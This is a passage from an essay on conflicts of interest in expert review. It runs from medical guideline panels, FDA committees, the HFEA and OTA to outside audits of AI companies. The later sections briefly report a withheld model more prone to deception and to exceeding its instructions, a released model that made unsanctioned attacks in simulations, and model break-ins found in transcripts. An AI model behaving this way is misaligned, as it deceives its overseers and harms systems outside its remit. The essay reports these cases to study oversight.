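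The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, published standards for panels that write clinical guidelines in *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011). Panels should avoid members with conflicts of interest. If that isn't possible, such members should be a minority and should not chair the panel. The standards count doctors who earn much of their income from the service under review as conflicted, so urologists should fill fewer than half the seats on a panel about prostate surgery.

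Members with a conflict can still decide a vote when they are a minority. On a panel of 12, five members with the same stake need only two of the other seven to vote with them for a majority. In 2015 the Guidelines International Network, an association of organisations that write guidelines, went further and said that nobody with a direct financial conflict should help decide the direction or strength of a recommendation. Under its principles, experts with conflicts may join the discussion of particular topics if the panel hears a balance of opinion.

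Experts who cannot vote can still influence a decision. Conant helped turn the 1949 committee against the hydrogen bomb in a weekend, mostly by argument, and a respected surgeon who speaks for an hour and then leaves the room could have a similar effect. Panels could reduce this risk by asking experts specific questions in writing, since Koehler found less bias in narrow judgements than in broad ones.

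There is little direct evidence that the voting rule improves guidelines. No trial seems to have randomly assigned panels to different rules, and the pooled studies of guidelines did not settle how much conflicts affect recommendations. Early compliance was also poor. Justin Kung and colleagues checked 114 American guidelines against the 2011 standards and found that fewer than half gave any information about conflicts. Among those that did, 71% of the chairs had a conflict.

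The US Preventive Services Task Force, whose members are experts in prevention and primary care, shows what a panel may lose by leaving specialists out. In 2012 it recommended against routine PSA testing for prostate cancer, and urologists complained that none of its members was a urologist. In 2018 it softened its advice for men aged 55 to 69, leaving the choice to each man and his doctor. By then a European trial had followed its participants for longer, and more men with low-risk tumours were choosing monitoring over treatment.

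New evidence can explain that change, so the change does not prove that the 2012 panel lacked competence. A panel with urologists might have foreseen the spread of monitoring, but urologists in the 1998 survey had mostly favoured surgery. The lack of urologists more clearly damaged trust, because the doctors who had to follow the advice could dismiss it as the work of people who did not treat the disease.

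### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on many new drugs, then makes its own decision. Members with financial conflicts need a waiver to take part. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of them, but only 1% of members stepped aside. Excluding the votes of people with conflicts usually made the margin less favourable to the drug, but never reversed the majority's decision.

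In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) compared how nearly 1,400 members with different kinds of ties voted over 15 years. Members without ties voted for the sponsor's product about 52% of the time, compared with 63% for those with a financial tie only to the sponsor and 84% for those who sat on an advisory board only for the sponsor. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no bias toward the sponsor.

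These figures help explain why removing votes seldom changed an outcome. Replacing three unconflicted members of a committee of 12 with three who advise only the sponsor would add about one favourable vote on average. That would change the outcome only when the committee is nearly evenly split.

Pham-Kanter's last result is encouraging for choosing between drugs but not for judging a whole field. Someone who consults for every drug company has little reason to prefer one company's product, but still gains if the industry does well. Likewise, a researcher with ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic might compare their models fairly and still have a stake in whether anyone builds stronger ones.

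The FDA also lost some expertise under strict rules. Eastern Research Group, a consultancy the agency hired, reported in 2007 that members who needed waivers tended to have more expertise than those who did not. Congress limited waivers that year and lifted the limit in 2012, after complaints that seats had become hard to fill. The agency had reason to want a finding that supported flexible rules, but the finding is plausible because companies seek advice from the people who know most.

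The FDA's own staff make the final decision. Audrey Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that the agency departed from the committees' advice in 22% of cases between 2008 and 2015, usually by being stricter.

### A majority from outside the field

Britain applies a similar idea to a regulator. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. The 1990 Act that created it bars three groups from serving as chair or deputy chair:

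- anyone who is or has been a registered doctor
- anyone who is or has been concerned with keeping or using eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body
- anyone who has directly commissioned or funded research of that kind, or helped decide to do so

At least a third but fewer than half of the other members must come from these groups, so the law guarantees insiders a place while limiting their number. The groups are broad enough that a retired dermatologist could not chair the authority, even if she had never worked with embryos.

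The rule's effect is hard to judge because Britain has no similar authority run by fertility doctors to compare it with. Even with the rule, the HFEA would lose money if fertility treatment stopped, because most of its income comes from a fee that clinics pay for each treatment cycle. But Parliament sets the limits, including a ban on keeping embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days, and the HFEA decides who may work within them, so it does not have to judge whether the whole field should exist.

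### Citizens who question the experts

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, had people from outside the field judge technologies. From 1987 it held consensus conferences, each with about 15 lay volunteers chosen to differ in age, education and occupation. They spent two weekends learning about a technology and writing questions, and helped choose the experts who would answer them. After questioning those experts in public for a day or two, the volunteers wrote a report on their own. The experts could then correct factual mistakes but not change the conclusions.

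These panels could say that a technology should not go ahead. After a 1987 conference on gene technology, the Danish parliament left animal projects out of a biotechnology research programme. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, it decided against general use of the method. Politicians may have been sceptical already, so the panels' effect is uncertain. Their influence also depended on politicians' goodwill. The board lost its public funding in 2011 and continued as a private foundation.

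Elsewhere such panels have had less effect. David Guston (1999) evaluated the first American consensus conference, at which 15 people from the Boston area discussed telecommunications and democracy in 1997. No legislature had asked for the panel's advice, and Guston found no sign that the conference had changed policy, though the people involved had learned from it.

Lay panels also depend on whoever prepares their briefing. Britain's first consensus conference, on plant biotechnology in 1994, received money from a research council that funded biotechnology. The Science Museum ran the event, which put some distance between the funder and the panel, but critics still thought the organisers had framed the subject too narrowly. Narrow framing matters because citizens cannot easily ask about alternatives they have never heard of. The Danish practice of letting the panel write the questions and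 choose among experts reduces this problem if the list of experts includes some critics.

### Congress's own experts

A legislature can instead employ people who understand a technology but do not work in the industry. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and put it under a board with equal numbers of members from each party. For each study, the office assembled an advisory panel of scientists, company representatives and critics. The panel commented on drafts, but OTA's staff wrote the report and was responsible for it, so the panelists did not have to agree and none had a veto.

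In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote a paper for OTA on using space weapons to shoot down nuclear missiles. He concluded that the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to guide policy. The Defense Department, which ran the programme, asked OTA to withdraw the paper. OTA had outside experts review it and then stood by it. An adviser funded by the Defense Department would have found it much harder to refuse.

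The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $20 million a year. Many of its studies took more than a year, so some arrived too late for the decisions they were meant to inform. It usually set out options without recommending one, leaving elected politicians to decide whether a technology should continue. OTA was independent of industry but depended on Congress for its funding, and Congress abolished it in 1995.

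### What METR could check at Anthropic

AI companies began to admit outside reviewers on terms the companies set. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight" because the reviewers relied solely on the company's internal version of the report.

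They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples found only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

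Jurkovic and colleagues could not check whether the internal report was complete or accurate. Anthropic could also veto their review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and they say they changed none of their conclusions while the company was checking the text. A reader who trusts them can therefore learn a good deal about the quality of Anthropic's argument, but much less about what happened inside the company.

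Anthropic has since given METR more access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six evaluators now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk staff. The company can no longer veto their findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what falls into them. The first results appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could describe the redactions in general terms, but the public has to take more of its reasoning on trust than before.

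METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is some evidence of its independence. METR said in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

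Outside review can also help before anyone writes a verdict. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company came across the transcripts containing that case while gathering files to send to METR. The company's own staff found the case, but they might not have looked there if nobody outside the company had been waiting for the files.

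Critics doubt that this is a real check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit. The worry about social ties seems reasonable, since agents in the E-Settle experiment favoured their clients even when paid a fixed fee. But many people who can evaluate these models have worked or socialised with those who build them, so a strict rule against such ties could leave few competent evaluators.

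Even a fully independent auditor needs a standard to audit against. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An accountant can compare a company's books with accounting rules, but an AI evaluator still relies largely on judgement. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of the evidence, so that other people can argue over it and standards can develop.

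### Who hires the auditor

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January, and aim to have an independent committee of their boards meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The promises implement a September accord, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as self-regulation.

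Each company will apparently choose its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the next contract. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially, which is stricter than what the accord seems to require. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. But Anthropic still chose METR itself, whereas a public body could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat trial. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators, including their funding and independence.

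| Reviewer | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it can say or decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFEA | Government appoints members | Mostly clinics | Grants or refuses licences within limits set by Parliament |
| Danish citizens' panels | Board of Technology | Public funds, until 2011 | Could advise against a technology |
| OTA | Congress | Congress | Set out options |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Mainly donors | Publishes findings about risk, subject to redactions |
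| Auditors under the accord | Apparently each company | Apparently each company | Not yet clear |

METR's work at Anthropic and the accord's audits concern safety, which is only part of the question of whether to continue. An auditor could correctly report that a company follows its own rules and that its present models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That would not settle whether the company should train a stronger model, whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, or who should consent to that risk. The company could still present a favorable audit as permission to continue.

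### Who should have scrapped Astra 6.1

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company's head of safety systems said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task.

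Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praises the decision but objects that a private company made it. OpenAI gains from having the best model on the market, and after the news some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI keeps choosing well, a competitor that is behind may not. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

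A reader commented on the article that only the company that made the model can decide not to release it. This is right about withholding a model, since a company doesn't need a regulator's permission to do that. OpenAI's decision to withhold is also fairly credible, because it risked driving customers away just before its annual developer event. Jackson's argument matters when a company wants to release a model that it should not. A rule could therefore require both the company and a public authority to agree before a release.

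Suppose a company would approve 40% of unsafe models and 95% of safe ones, while a less expert authority would approve 20% of unsafe models and 80% of safe ones. If they judge independently, requiring both approvals lets through only 8% of unsafe models but also blocks 24% of safe ones. If the authority relies on the company's tests, the two will tend to make the same mistakes, and as many as 20% of unsafe models could get through. These figures are invented, but they show why an authority needs its own testers. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has them. It reported that GPT-6 Astra, which had already been released, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations.

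OpenAI gave up one version of a model but said it would use the same underlying model to build later versions of GPT-6. A government that could only approve or refuse finished products would have no say over whether the company should train more powerful models.

### Less knowledge and other interests

Limiting insiders' power gives more of it to people who know less and have interests of their own. The public gains nothing if decisions become less competent and are just biased in a different direction. A regulator may refuse a good product because the public blames regulators for disasters but not for cures that never arrive. A politician may want a popular verdict before an election, and an advocacy group invited in place of a company scientist may have a stake in the danger being serious.

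Theory supports part of this objection. In the cheap-talk example, the public did better when a mildly biased insider made the decision than when the insider only gave advice. But the error from letting the insider decide grows with the square of the bias. Once the bias passes about 0.29, nearly three times the bias in that example, the public would do better to ignore the insider and choose the middle of the scale. So the case for leaving decisions to insiders is good when their interests are close to the public's, as they often are when engineers choose between two designs, but much weaker when one possible answer would end their careers.

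The model also assumes that nobody can check the advice. Real institutions can hire their own experts, as OTA did, or hear from specialists with opposing stakes. They can also ask insiders only about the parts of a question that insiders understand best. Insiders then advise without deciding, and decision-makers lose much less knowledge than they would by excluding insiders altogether.

Britain let insiders inform its decision on mitochondrial donation without making it. This fertility treatment uses part of a donor's egg to prevent a mother from passing on certain serious diseases. Researchers in Newcastle who wanted to offer it supplied much of the evidence. From 2011 the fertility regulator, the HFEA, had a panel of scientists review the treatment's safety and effectiveness several times, and it consulted the public about the ethics. In February 2015 the House of Commons voted by 382 to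 128 to allow the treatment, and the Lords agreed. The HFEA now decides case by case who may have it. The Newcastle team reported the first eight births in 2025.

That process took four years to reach a vote. AI companies replace their models much faster than that, so a legislature could not vote on each one. It could set limits for whole classes of models and leave a separate authority to apply them, as Parliament did for embryos.
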